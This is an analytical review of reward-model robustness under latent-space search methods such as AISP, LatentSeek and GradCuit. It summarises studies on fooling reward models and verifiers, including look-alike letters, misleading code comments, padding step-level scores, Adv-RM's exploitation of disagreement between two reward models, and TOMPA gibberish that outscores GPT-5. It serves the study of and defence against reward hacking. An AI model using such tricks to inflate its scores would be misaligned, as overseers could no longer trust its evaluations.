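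If AISP behaves like reinforcement learning, its reward score may be a better guide to overoptimisation than its 90.6 nats. With Llama 3 8B on the SHP prompts, AISP's average score was only about one point above Best-of-N's, which would suggest a modest increase in risk. But reinforcement learning trains one policy on many prompts, which favours errors that recur across them. AISP searches separately for each prompt, so it can also exploit an error that occurs only on that prompt.

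## What kinds of text fool reward models?

A search can exploit a reward model's errors only if it can reach them. Even a short search that stays close to ordinary writing will find errors to exploit if a synonym or a change of layout shifts the score, but it should be much safer if all the large errors are in bizarre text. Researchers have tested reward models on both kinds of text, with methods that range from simple edits to training a language model solely to earn undeserved scores. None of these experiments used latent-space search, but they give an idea of how much effort it takes to fool a reward model.

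### Edits that keep the meaning

The simplest test changes the wording of two answers but not their relative quality, and checks whether the reward model still picks the right one. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such edits to RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They designed the edits by hand and did not tune them against any model. They tested seven ordinary reward models and three language models that read both answers and name the better one. The table gives the percentage of pairs that one model of each type ranked correctly, before and after the edit:

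| Edit | Skywork reward model, 8B | Skywork judge, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt and both answers | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
| Replace letters with identical-looking foreign ones | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
| Delete a letter from 30% of words | 91 → 88 | 92 → 90 |
| Swap the two answers' formats (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| Label correct code "bad" and wrong code "good" | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |
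| Label both programs "bad" | 93 → 93 | 99 → 99 |

Paraphrasing typically lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points. Replacing letters with look-alikes lowered it by 20 to 39 points, although a human reader would see no difference. Ordinary typos did much less harm. Misleading code comments pushed eight of the ten models below 50%, which is worse than chance. Two models ranked the programs as well as before when both carried the same comment, so the comments did damage only when they pointed to the wrong program.

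The paraphrasing result may overstate the problem. A strong language model rewrote both answers, and if the worse answer's flaw was clumsy writing, the rewrite may have fixed it. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand. This objection does not apply to the look-alike letters or the swapped formats.

A search benefits only from errors that raise a score, whereas these accuracy figures also count errors that lower the better answer's score. Still, a search can exploit any sensitivity to wording. Suppose a goldfish poem has 32 equally good paraphrases whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring one will be about 1 point above average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters should prefer it to an average one 73% of the time, but they would actually split evenly.

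In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much edits lower the probability that a reward model gives to the better answer winning. This probability can fall from 95% to 60% without changing the ranking. They calculated an effect size by dividing the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. For example, an average drop of 5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 20 gives an effect size of 0.25. To check whether chance could explain the result, they flipped the sign of each drop at random, repeated this many times, and counted how often the result was as large as the real one.

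One study tested 26 reward models with ten edits to their input. Five edits added noise to the prompt, such as typos or a stray web link, and five changed the style of the answers. On chat prompts, the changes to the answers did more harm. Swapping in synonyms caused a statistically significant drop in performance for 20 of the 26 models, and translation did so for 22. Mathematics and code were much less affected than chat and safety. According to the paper's text, 21 models failed on both prompt and answer edits, but its table shows significant drops on both for only 15 models, and on at least one for 22.

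The sample includes UltraRM and Eurus, the two reward models in the AISP experiments. Synonyms had an effect size of 0.27 on UltraRM and 0.21 on Eurus. Longer answers and Markdown formatting each had a larger effect on Eurus, of about 0.4. AISP therefore optimised against reward models known to be sensitive to wording, though an effect size doesn't measure how many points a search could gain from that sensitivity.

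Zang and colleagues also used ten of the reward models to train two policies each, one on clean data and one with perturbed prompts and answers. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the policy trained on perturbed data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. They had picked five models with low sensitivity and five with high sensitivity, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26.

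### Scoring a solution step by step

Some searches on mathematics problems use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Programs often average these scores to rate the whole solution, and this creates an obvious loophole. If a solution has k steps and someone adds m more, the average changes by

m/(k + m) × (average score of the added steps − original average)

A wrong solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 has an average score of 0.6. Adding two sentences that restate earlier results and score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.7 without correcting anything.

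In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested this edit and two others on five process reward models. The second edit reordered independent steps, and the third added phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition". None of the edits changed the final answer. The tests used 4,687 solutions, and the researchers had asked a language model to insert an error into half of the solutions they generated.

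The models had different weaknesses. Reordering lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation between score and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23. Restatements raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than a tenth for 48% of the solutions, but lowered its correlation only from 0.43 to 0.35. The correlation matters more for a search, because raising the scores of right and wrong solutions equally would not change which one the search selects. Confident phrases had little effect on any model's correlation. Neutral filler barely changed Math-Shepherd's correlation, so extra text alone was not enough to make its scores much less reliable.

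Part of the reordering effect may be legitimate, because some invalid reorderings probably remained in the data. Human annotators judged 11.3% of the reordered solutions they checked to be invalid, usually because a step came before something it relied on. At that rate, about 565 of the original 5,000 solutions would have invalid reorderings, but the researchers removed only 313 solutions for any reason.

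As a control, Shihab and colleagues asked an ordinary chat model to judge whether a solution was correct, a setup that resembles the scorers in LatentSeek and GradCuit. Before any edits, its judgments had a correlation of 0.34 with correctness, lower than for four of the five process reward models, but no edit reduced that correlation by more than 0.014.

These edits cover only changes that people thought of in advance. Wu and colleagues expect edits learned against a particular model to do more damage than their own, and the attacks described below confirm this.

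### Readable answers that divide two reward models

To find bad answers that a reward model scores highly, an attacker needs a way to tell which answers are bad, and asking people every time would be slow. Bukharin and colleagues instead use a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second scores very low. A large gap between the scores marks the answer as unfamiliar, and the low score suggests that it is also poor.

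Adv-RM uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

r₁ − λ·r₂ if r₁ > T, and r₁ − C otherwise

Here r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the other model's score, and T is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The researchers put both models' scores on a common scale. The constant C ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. λ is usually greater than 1, so the attacker gains more from a very low r₂ than from a very high r₁.

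Suppose λ is 2 and T is 0. An excellent goldfish poem that scores 2 with both reward models gets 2 − 4 = −2. A strange poem that scores 0.5 with the target and −3 with the other model gets 0.5 + 6 = 6.5, so training favours the strange poem even though the target gives it a lower score.

The researchers attacked three of the best reward models of the time. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored the new answer above an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they also trained a policy simply to raise the target's score, for three times as many steps as gave the best results, and tried a program that swaps words for synonyms. Each figure comes from about 50 answers, with a standard error of up to 6 points:

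| Target | Adv-RM | Prolonged training on the score | Synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The gap between the first two columns matters for latent-space search. Long training on the score alone mostly produced answers that were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Adding the second reward model made the attack several times more successful. In a related test with smaller models, giving the two reward models equal weight cut the success rate from 93% to 16%, so the attack's success depended largely on seeking answers with a very low r₂.

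The reward models had different weaknesses. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, while the two Nemotron models overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle and answers with missing punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another. Language models were unreliable at judging whether an attack had worked. For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, but one language model confirmed only 24%, possibly because the same answers fooled it too.

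### Steering each token towards the wrong score

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for errors while the text is being written. Their method, REFORM, resembles ARGS but uses the reward model's guidance to expose its mistakes. To find bad answers with high scores, they first train a policy on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write answers people would reject. At each position they take this policy's five most probable tokens and choose the one that maximises

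r(text so far + token) + α · log P(token)

The first term raises the reward score, the second keeps the text fluent, and α sets the balance between them. A reverse search uses a policy trained on normal preferences to find good answers with low scores.

ARGS's weakness is that it scores unfinished text. This matters less for REFORM, which also scores the finished answer and keeps it only if the reward model ranks it wrongly. The experiments used reward models with 7 billion or 14 billion parameters and two datasets about harmful requests. In one example, a misspelled version of a harmful answer scored 6.0, compared with 2.8 for the original. In another, a polite but garbled refusal scored −3.6, far below two answers that went along with a harmful prank.

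Choosing from ten or more tokens instead of five exposed more bad answers that the reward model overrated, but it made the text less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five to avoid training on meaningless text. A latent-space search faces the same trade-off when its noise or step size grows, and it has no separate fluency term unless someone adds one.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

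The most extreme test so far does not require the text to make sense. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to get higher scores from a reward model. A fixed substitution table turned each answer into gibberish by replacing its tokens with others before the reward model scored it. The attack, TOMPA, needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights, and does not penalise drift from the original language model.

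The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The researchers tried two kinds of substitution table and repeated the experiment on a related reward model built on Qwen. They scored eight outputs for each of 100 prompts and compared them with answers by GPT-5, an OpenAI model. The table gives average scores, with the share of outputs that beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt in brackets:

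| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1%) |
| TOMPA, first table | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| TOMPA, second table | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

The outputs were jumbles of repeated fragments from several languages and computer code. With the second table, they scored an average of 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based model. Taken literally, a gap that size implies that raters would prefer the GPT-5 answer about once in 260 billion comparisons.

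The reward model gave low scores to nearly all nonsense, but optimisation found the rare exceptions. Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's text, and the second table's gibberish averaged −18.2 before training began, even lower than random tokens, so oddness alone does not explain these high scores.

The best and worst of eight random strings differed by only about 1.8 points on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.64. If the scores are roughly normal, a GPT-5 answer lies more than 30 standard deviations above the average random string, so Best-of-N sampling of random strings would practically never score that high. TOMPA reached such scores because each round of training built on the one before. AISP also builds on its earlier rounds, so tests of a reward model on random or lightly damaged text are weak evidence of how it will hold up against either method.

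Zhang and colleagues also cut the first table's outputs short and scored what remained. On the Llama-based model, every shortened version scored lower on average than GPT-5, even the one that kept 1,792 of the 2,048 tokens. Restoring the last 256 tokens raised the average from about 7 to above 30. The researchers attribute this to length, but the cuts also removed the ending. Training had rewarded only complete outputs, and a reward model of this kind usually computes its score at the last token, so a particular ending may matter as much as length.

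The shortest versions, at 256 tokens, had negative scores and were still twice as long as the longest AISP texts. This is mildly reassuring about AISP, but an attacker trained to write short gibberish might have found some that scored well.

The attack was weaker on the Qwen-based model. The gibberish still outscored GPT-5 more than nine times in ten, but by an average of 7 to 9 points instead of 16 to 26. Two models from the same developer are too few to tell whether the base model caused the difference.

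### Does retraining on the failures help?

Developers can add the failures these attacks find to a reward model's training data and retrain it. This has worked fairly well against failures similar to the ones added.

Bukharin and colleagues paired each attack with an above-average ordinary answer, marked the attack as rejected and retrained the reward model from scratch on the original data plus about 1,000 such pairs. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took about three times as much compute as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike.

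These reward models had 8 billion parameters and were not the three leading ones attacked earlier. The researchers tested them against fresh Adv-RM attacks and in ordinary policy training, but not against other methods of attack. Policy training is still a useful test for latent-space search because it steadily optimizes for a higher score without looking for disagreement between reward models. Adv-RM does look for disagreement, so it does not target bad answers that both reward models overrate.

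REFORM drew its additions from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently, enlarging the dataset by about 10%. After retraining, Pathmanathan and Huang tested the model on text that a separate language model had edited by adding padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. The reward model held up better than before on average, though slightly worse against capital letters. Its accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. REFORM did not generate the test edits, but it had found failures involving misspelling, capital letters and padding, so most of the weaknesses tested were already known. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim general robustness, and they suggest that strong guarantees may need methods that work on hidden states, since nobody can list every possible text.

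The best evidence that such training carries over to unfamiliar edits comes from Wu and colleagues, who did not use discovered failures at all. They trained a reward model to give each answer and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding this penalty:

α · (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))²

On the hardest chat prompts, the average loss of accuracy under all the edits fell from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, even though most of those edits did not resemble paraphrases. Part of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the unedited pairs, which dropped from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. The new model was also better at choosing among 64 ordinary samples, according to a judge model that preferred its choices in up to 59% of cases.

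Zhang and colleagues left defences against TOMPA to future work, so it remains unknown whether any of these retrained models would resist it. Retraining could also do harm. Adv-RM assumes that a strange answer with a very low second score is poor, and labels it as bad without human review. A reward model trained to reject anything strange might also reject correct solutions with odd reasoning, like some of LatentSeek's.

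### How close is latent-space search to an attack?

AISP and TOMPA both change text in whatever way raises a reward model's score, but AISP has much less opportunity to find text that fools the model. It stops after 1,024 texts per prompt, whereas TOMPA trains on 10,000 prompts and can apply a trick learned on one prompt to all the others. AISP also starts with fluent text.

The starting point may matter more than the number of steps. TOMPA's substitution table forced it to start with gibberish, and its scores then rose from −18. A search that starts with sensible answers would have to accept a huge drop in score to reach that kind of text. AISP is unlikely to reach it because it gives almost no weight to texts that score far below the best in their round. This argument is weaker for partly damaged text. Adv-RM also started from an ordinary chat model and still learned to put gibberish in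 the middle of otherwise normal answers, though it had a second reward model to guide it.

AISP uses no second reward model, so the closest comparison is with the policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained for too long on the score alone. About one in five of its outputs scored higher than an ordinary answer that human judges preferred. That figure doesn't apply directly to AISP, which searches separately for each prompt, but it suggests looking first for readable answers with favoured phrases, extra formatting or needless length, which the reward models in the editing studies often scored wrongly.

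LatentSeek and GradCuit make too few updates to learn much about fooling their scorers. The chat-model judge in the step-by-step tests, which resembles those scorers, was also hard to mislead with simple edits. But Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding a short stock phrase was enough to earn a high score from other judges. If such a phrase appeared by chance anywhere in a solution, it could end LatentSeek's search early, while in GradCuit it would have to appear in the final answer.

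## What happened when scorers were tested on latent-search output?

Papers on four latent-search methods give direct evidence about scorers. For AISP, Kanai and colleagues compared a reward model's scores with GPT-4's preferences and also ran tests whose answers could be checked. In LatentSeek, Soft Reasoning and GradCuit, the policy scores its own answers. Most of the problems were mathematical, so the researchers could compare the results with known solutions.

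### AISP: higher scores, slightly more preferred

Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with Best-of-N, giving both 1,024 candidates per prompt. They used 1,000 random entries from the test sets of SHP and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. With Llama 3 8B as the policy and UltraRM as the reward model, AISP's average score on SHP was −1.39, compared with −2.38 for Best-of-N. On HH-RLHF, AISP averaged −2.45 and Best-of-N averaged −2.62.

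The paper reports gains of up to about 40% for AISP, which is the difference of 0.99 divided by 2.38. That percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If UltraRM added 3 to every score, the averages would become 0.62 and 1.61, a gain of 160%, while adding 10 would make the gain 13%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters should prefer the higher-scoring of two answers about 73% of the time when their scores differ by 0.99 points.

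GPT-4's preferences were much closer to even. For each combination of policy, reward model and dataset, it compared 100 random pairs of answers, and the researchers averaged three trials. These are the results for the runs guided by UltraRM, in order of score gain:

| Prompts and policy | AISP's score gain | Prefers AISP | Draw | Prefers Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Gemma 3 4B | 1.04 | 53.0% | 5.7% | 41.3% |
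| SHP, Llama 3 8B | 0.99 | 51.3% | 6.7% | 42.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma 3 4B | 0.42 | 44.0% | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| SHP, Vicuna 7B | 0.32 | 35.3% | 30.3% | 34.3% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna 7B | 0.22 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3 8B | 0.17 | 41.0% | 18.0% | 41.0% |

AISP's lead in GPT-4's judgments grew with its lead in UltraRM score, from zero in the bottom two rows to about 12 points in the top row. If the search had mainly exploited UltraRM's mistakes, larger gains in UltraRM score would probably not have come with larger leads in GPT-4's judgments.

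AISP's leads were small for the score gaps, though. Leaving out draws, GPT-4 chose AISP's answer in 55% of the Llama comparisons on SHP, well short of the 73% predicted from the average gap. Some of the shortfall comes from averaging. If the gap varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected share would be only about 59%. GPT-4 may also judge answers differently from the raters whose preferences UltraRM learned. Showing that UltraRM's scores are less reliable on AISP's text would require having GPT-4 compare pairs of ordinary samples with equally large gaps.

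With only 100 pairs, AISP's 9.3-point lead with Llama on SHP has a standard error of about 9.6 points for one trial. Averaging three independent trials would reduce this to about 5.5 points, though the reduction would be smaller if the trials reused the same prompts. Reliably detecting a 9.3-point lead would take about 800 independent pairs. The tie on HH-RLHF is just as uncertain, and either method could have a modest lead there.

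Another problem is that the prompt template always puts AISP's answer first, and the paper doesn't mention swapping the order. Language models used as judges often favour one position. Kanai and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore the order, but running each comparison both ways would have been a stronger safeguard. If GPT-4 favoured the first answer, the ties on HH-RLHF would hide a slight preference for Best-of-N. The researchers also told GPT-4 to reward detail, which a reward model may overrate too.

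UltraRM did the final scoring in the six runs guided by Eurus, so these runs show whether gains made under one reward model appear under another. The average UltraRM score was higher for AISP than for Best-of-N with truncated sampling in all six runs, by 0.11 to 0.67 points on SHP but by at most 0.06 on HH-RLHF. The gains on SHP therefore weren't just a quirk of Eurus. But Kanai and colleagues don't report Eurus's own scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain under Eurus carried over.

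AISP's advantage also depended on the budget. With 512 candidates and UltraRM, its advantage was between 0.03 and 0.51 points on SHP and almost zero on HH-RLHF. All the scores in this test were much lower than in the main one. For example, Best-of-N with Llama on HH-RLHF averaged −5.07, compared with −2.62 in the main test. Halving the candidates does not explain such a large drop. Other settings probably differed too, so the two tests do not show how quality changes as the search continues.

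### AISP on questions with checkable answers

Tests that do not rely on another model's taste are more informative. Kanai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, on the programming benchmark HumanEval and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They kept the search settings from SHP:

| Test | Reward model | Best-of-N | AISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Eurus | 66.0% | 67.5% |
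| HumanEval, up to 128 tokens | UltraRM | 34.1% | 41.4% |
| HumanEval, up to 1,024 tokens | Eurus | 39.0% | 43.9% |
| TruthfulQA, BLEU | UltraRM | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| TruthfulQA, ROUGE-1 | UltraRM | 45.8% | 47.9% |

AISP did at least slightly better in every comparison. HumanEval runs each program against tests, so a persuasive style cannot raise the score. AISP solved 12 and 8 more of the 164 problems in the two HumanEval rows, which is encouraging but could be partly due to chance. The GSM8K difference is small enough to be noise.

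TruthfulQA is a weaker check of truthfulness than its name suggests, because the scores used here, BLEU and ROUGE-1, measure shared wording. An answer counts as truthful if it resembles the listed true answers more than the listed false ones, so a true answer in unusual words can fail. AISP also helped noticeably on only one of the two measures.

These are the best results in AISP's favour, because they show no loss of correctness compared with Best-of-N. However, both methods may already have searched past the point where accuracy peaks. The tables don't give accuracy for a single ordinary sample or for smaller numbers of candidates, so they wouldn't show a peak at, say, 50 candidates.

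### How often LatentSeek's self-scores were right

Li and colleagues checked LatentSeek's scorer. They collected every answer the search had explored on GSM8K, treated a score above −0.2 as acceptance, and compared the verdicts with the known solutions. The verdicts agreed with the solutions 82.7% of the time, averaged over five policies.

This cut-off is generous. The correctness check carries only one sixth of the total weight. If the program rescales the total evenly to the range from −1 to 0, an answer that fails only this check scores about −0.17 and still counts as accepted. The 82.7% is for the combined score, and the figure for the correctness check alone may be higher.

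The average also mixes searched text with ordinary text, since LatentSeek's first answer to every problem is an ordinary one. The average number of updates gives a rough idea of the mixture:

| Policy | Average updates | Explored answers that came from the search | Self-score accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 12% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.55 | 35% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 37% | 80.5% |
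| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.52 | 60% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.59 | 82% | 77.2% |

Scores were less accurate when more of the text came from the search. The scorer may have struggled with searched text, but there are two other explanations. The smallest policy is probably also the worst judge, and most of the search's updates are on problems that the policy finds hard. Reporting each policy's accuracy separately for first and later answers would have helped, though the later answers would still come mostly from harder problems.

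Even 89.8% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen2.5 14B's first answers were right 91.8% of the time. A scorer that accepted every answer would have agreed with the solutions between 81% and 93% of the time, depending on how many later answers were right.

The self-scores were still useful. When Li and colleagues replaced them with a constant −1, average accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.0%, barely above the 61.6% for a single ordinary answer. They conclude that the scores guide the optimisation. But a constant −1 also removes the signal to stop, so the program keeps editing answers that were already right. This probably explains most of the loss, because the program makes so few updates per problem.

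### A reward model in LatentSeek

An appendix to the LatentSeek paper tests a public reward model for mathematics in place of the self-scores. It is the only such test in the paper, and covers GSM8K with one of the two answer formats. Li and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Policy | Single ordinary answer | Search with reward model | Search with self-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 65.2% | 61.2% | 80.2% |
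| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.3% | 28.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.4% | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 76.8% | 83.7% |
| Average | 61.6% | 64.8% | 77.2% |

The reward model raised average accuracy by only 3.2 points, less than 2 points more than the constant score did. For two of the policies, the search gave worse results than keeping the first answer. Li and colleagues blame noisy scores and conclude that public reward models for finished answers are not yet robust enough for this search.

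That conclusion is too broad to rest on one reward model, and the test doesn't show why that model failed. It may have misjudged LatentSeek's clashing words. The search also compares each score with a fixed threshold to decide when to stop. Because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary and differs for every prompt, a threshold that suits one problem may stop the search too early on another. This format also put the reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format that the reward model may rarely have seen. Running the same reward model in Best-of-N on ordinary JSON answers would have shown whether the search caused the failure.

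### What a perfect checker can show

Li and colleagues also ran LatentSeek with a checker that had access to the solutions. It returned 0 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Compared with self-scoring, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K, from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500 and from 8.6% to 13.0% on AIME 2024, an average gain of 10.7 points.

So the search could reach many correct answers that the self-scored version never returned. The self-scorer presumably accepted some wrong answers too early and rejected some right ones, which the next update then replaced. The 10.7 points are a rough estimate of the loss from such errors.

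The results with the perfect checker don't estimate what a better reward model would achieve. With this checker, the search stops at the first right answer, so a problem counts as solved if any of up to 11 texts ends correctly. A user with such a checker would already have the solution. The checker also gives full credit to answers that are right by luck, which matters more as the number of attempts grows.

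In one extreme case, Qwen2.5 1.5B solved 23.3% of the AIME problems with up to 256 updates. Even a perfect checker cannot distinguish a solution from a lucky guess, and AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random up to 256 times per problem, stopping when the checker accepted an answer, would therefore solve about 23% of them. Qwen surely did not guess uniformly, and the 82.8% it scored on MATH-500 under the same policy is harder to get by luck.

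With self-scoring, accuracy on GSM8K rose quickly over the first updates and then levelled off. The researchers attribute the plateau to the scorer's errors, but add that accuracy eventually rose past it with many more updates. They do not report the lasting decline that overoptimisation would cause. However, LatentSeek stops when it accepts an answer, so extra updates affect only problems whose earlier answers it rejected. It therefore cannot replace an accepted answer with a higher-scoring but worse one, as a longer search like AISP could.

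### Right answers from garbled reasoning

In one example from Li and colleagues, the policy had to find how far each of two trains travelled. Without the search, it wrongly answered 197.5 miles. After the search, its solution began "Let find this, let'll more understand it down step two andLet" and ended with the correct answer, 230. LatentSeek had edited only the opening, and the policy was writing normal sentences again by the end.

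A scorer that penalises bad writing might reject this solution and return the fluent but wrong one. LatentSeek's scorer could make this mistake because it checks the calculations and the understanding of the problem as well as the final number. A reward model trained on tidy solutions is probably more likely to make it.

Ignoring the reasoning also has a drawback, because a scorer that reads only the last number misses hints of error in the text. *GradCuit* gives an example in which LatentSeek changed one wrong answer into another and produced the words "that that" along the way. Such garbling can be a useful hint, since incoherent answers were usually wrong in the Auto Steer experiments. How much it matters for LatentSeek depends on how often its garbled solutions are correct, which neither paper reports. The scorer should treat garbling as a reason for doubt if few of them are correct and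 ignore it if most are.

### Soft Reasoning: better verdicts, similar answers

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of using the policy as a verifier in Soft Reasoning. It could judge each candidate separately or all of them together. Alternatively, it could write a fresh answer, again from one candidate or from the whole batch, and accept the candidates that matched. The table shows how often the verdicts were right, with the search's final accuracy in brackets, for a Llama policy that saw no worked examples:

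| Verifier | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one candidate | 75.9% (76.3%) | 60.9% (28.1%) | 82.7% (83.0%) | 63.9% (63.0%) |
| Judge the batch | 80.4% (77.4%) | 46.8% (26.5%) | 87.5% (86.5%) | 67.3% (67.1%) |
| Rewrite from one candidate | 78.0% (76.5%) | 40.7% (27.6%) | 82.7% (84.3%) | 71.7% (66.4%) |
| Rewrite from the batch | 87.6% (79.4%) | 78.2% (28.2%) | 93.4% (88.2%) | 78.9% (67.2%) |

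GSM-Hard uses larger numbers than GSM8K, SVAMP contains simple word problems, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions. Rewriting from the batch gave the most accurate verdicts on all four datasets, and Zhu and colleagues made it their default.

More accurate verdicts sometimes made little difference to the final answers. On GSM-Hard, verdict accuracy ranged from 40.7% to 78.2%, but final accuracy ranged only from 26.5% to 28.2%. Most candidates on that benchmark were probably wrong, so a verifier could judge most of them correctly by rejecting nearly everything. Rejecting wrong candidates doesn't help when the search has found no right answer. At least one candidate was right for only 37.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, so even perfect verdicts on those candidates could not have raised final accuracy above 37.0%.

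On GSM8K, the search found the right answer for 91.8% of the problems but returned it for only 79.4%, so for about one problem in eight it found the right answer and returned a wrong one. The gap on StrategyQA was larger (93.7% against 67.2%), but its questions are yes-or-no, so any search that produces both answers includes the right one.

Removing the verifier and ranking candidates by token probabilities alone lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79.4% to 76.8%. For Qwen2 7B on SVAMP, the same change lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.5%. How much the verifier helps evidently depends on the policy and the problems. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, though the researchers repeated every configuration with five random seeds.

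### GradCuit: one verifier for samples and searches

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from *GradCuit*. The researchers used one verifier prompt for GradCuit, for LatentSeek and for Best-of-N with five ordinary samples. In each case the policy itself answered that prompt. They tested five policies on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with two answer formats. Averaging their results gives:

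| Method | Uses the verifier? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary answer | No | 57.9% |
| Best of five samples | Yes | 60.1% |
| LatentSeek | Yes | 60.8% |
| Most common of five answers | No | 62.1% |
| GradCuit | Yes | 64.5% |

The verifier was mediocre even on ordinary samples, where choosing the most common answer worked better. This was partly because the verifier only accepts or rejects samples, and when it accepted several, the program returned the last one. GradCuit still got better results with the same verifier, while generating an average of only 2.4 answers per problem.

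The paper gives only final accuracy, so its results don't show that the verifier was as accurate on searched answers as on sampled ones. GradCuit also adds a sentence to the prompt and decodes greedily, whereas the five samples were random. With one of the two answer formats, the added sentence alone raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62.0%. Moving the hidden states in random directions until the verifier accepted an answer raised it to 64.2%, and using the verifier's rejections to choose the direction raised it to 66.6%.

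The direction may explain less of the last step than it seems to. GradCuit's optimiser changes every number in the offset by about the step size, whereas the random version moves the whole offset by only that much. For a dozen tokens with 3,072 dimensions each, the first guided step is about 190 times as long as the random one. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

This verifier doesn't take the reasoning as input, so strange wording there can't affect its scores. Its accuracy can still change if the search produces different wrong answers, for example more plausible ones. A reward model that scores the whole text is vulnerable to both strange wording and different wrong answers.

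The new run of LatentSeek also casts doubt on its original gains. Li and colleagues had reported that LatentSeek raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 50.2% to 78.5% when the policy had to put its final answer in a box. In the new run, which allowed answers twice as long and used the simpler verifier, the same policy scored 81.7% without any search and 82.6% with LatentSeek. Many of the original failures may have been unfinished or badly formatted answers. LatentSeek's scorer gives a clear final answer double weight, so it would catch these even if it weren't good at recognising correct reasoning.

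### The missing comparison

None of the four teams reports one scorer's accuracy separately for sampled and searched answers to the same prompts, so their results don't establish whether a scorer is less reliable on searched answers, or by how much.

A researcher could measure this by collecting searched answers and ordinary samples for each problem, labeling them with an exact checker, and counting how often the reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one within each group. That comparison would still mix the effect of unusual wording with the effect of selection. A search keeps high-scoring answers, so the wrong ones that survive are those the reward model overrates, even if their wording is ordinary. Adding a third group of ordinary samples, chosen to have the same scores as the searched answers, would separate the two effects.

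Suppose the reward model ranked 85% of pairs correctly among all ordinary samples, 70% among high-scoring ordinary samples and 60% among searched answers. Selection for high scores would then explain 15 points of the loss, and other differences in searched text would explain the remaining 10. The GSM8K test of AISP already produced answers suitable for this comparison, up to 1,024 per problem from each method, and every problem has a known solution. However, Kanai and colleagues report only the accuracy of the final choices.

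## What changes when the scorer reads hidden states instead of text?

A reward model that reads only text gives the same words the same score, however the policy came to write them. Some scorers read the policy's hidden states instead. This takes little extra compute, because the policy has already computed those states while writing. But a search can then raise the score either by finding better text or by pushing the hidden state in a direction that the scorer rates highly while the words stay the same.

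If the score rises but the text stays the same, the search may return that text in place of a better candidate, or stop early because the score has passed a threshold.

### A score that rises while the text stays the same

The simplest scorer of this kind is a linear value function, which multiplies the pre-logit z by a fixed vector w:

V(z) = w·z

The gradient of V is w itself, so gradient ascent moves z along w. An edit of size η gives

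V(z + ηw) = V(z) + η‖w‖²

The gain depends only on η and the length of w. The text does not enter into it.

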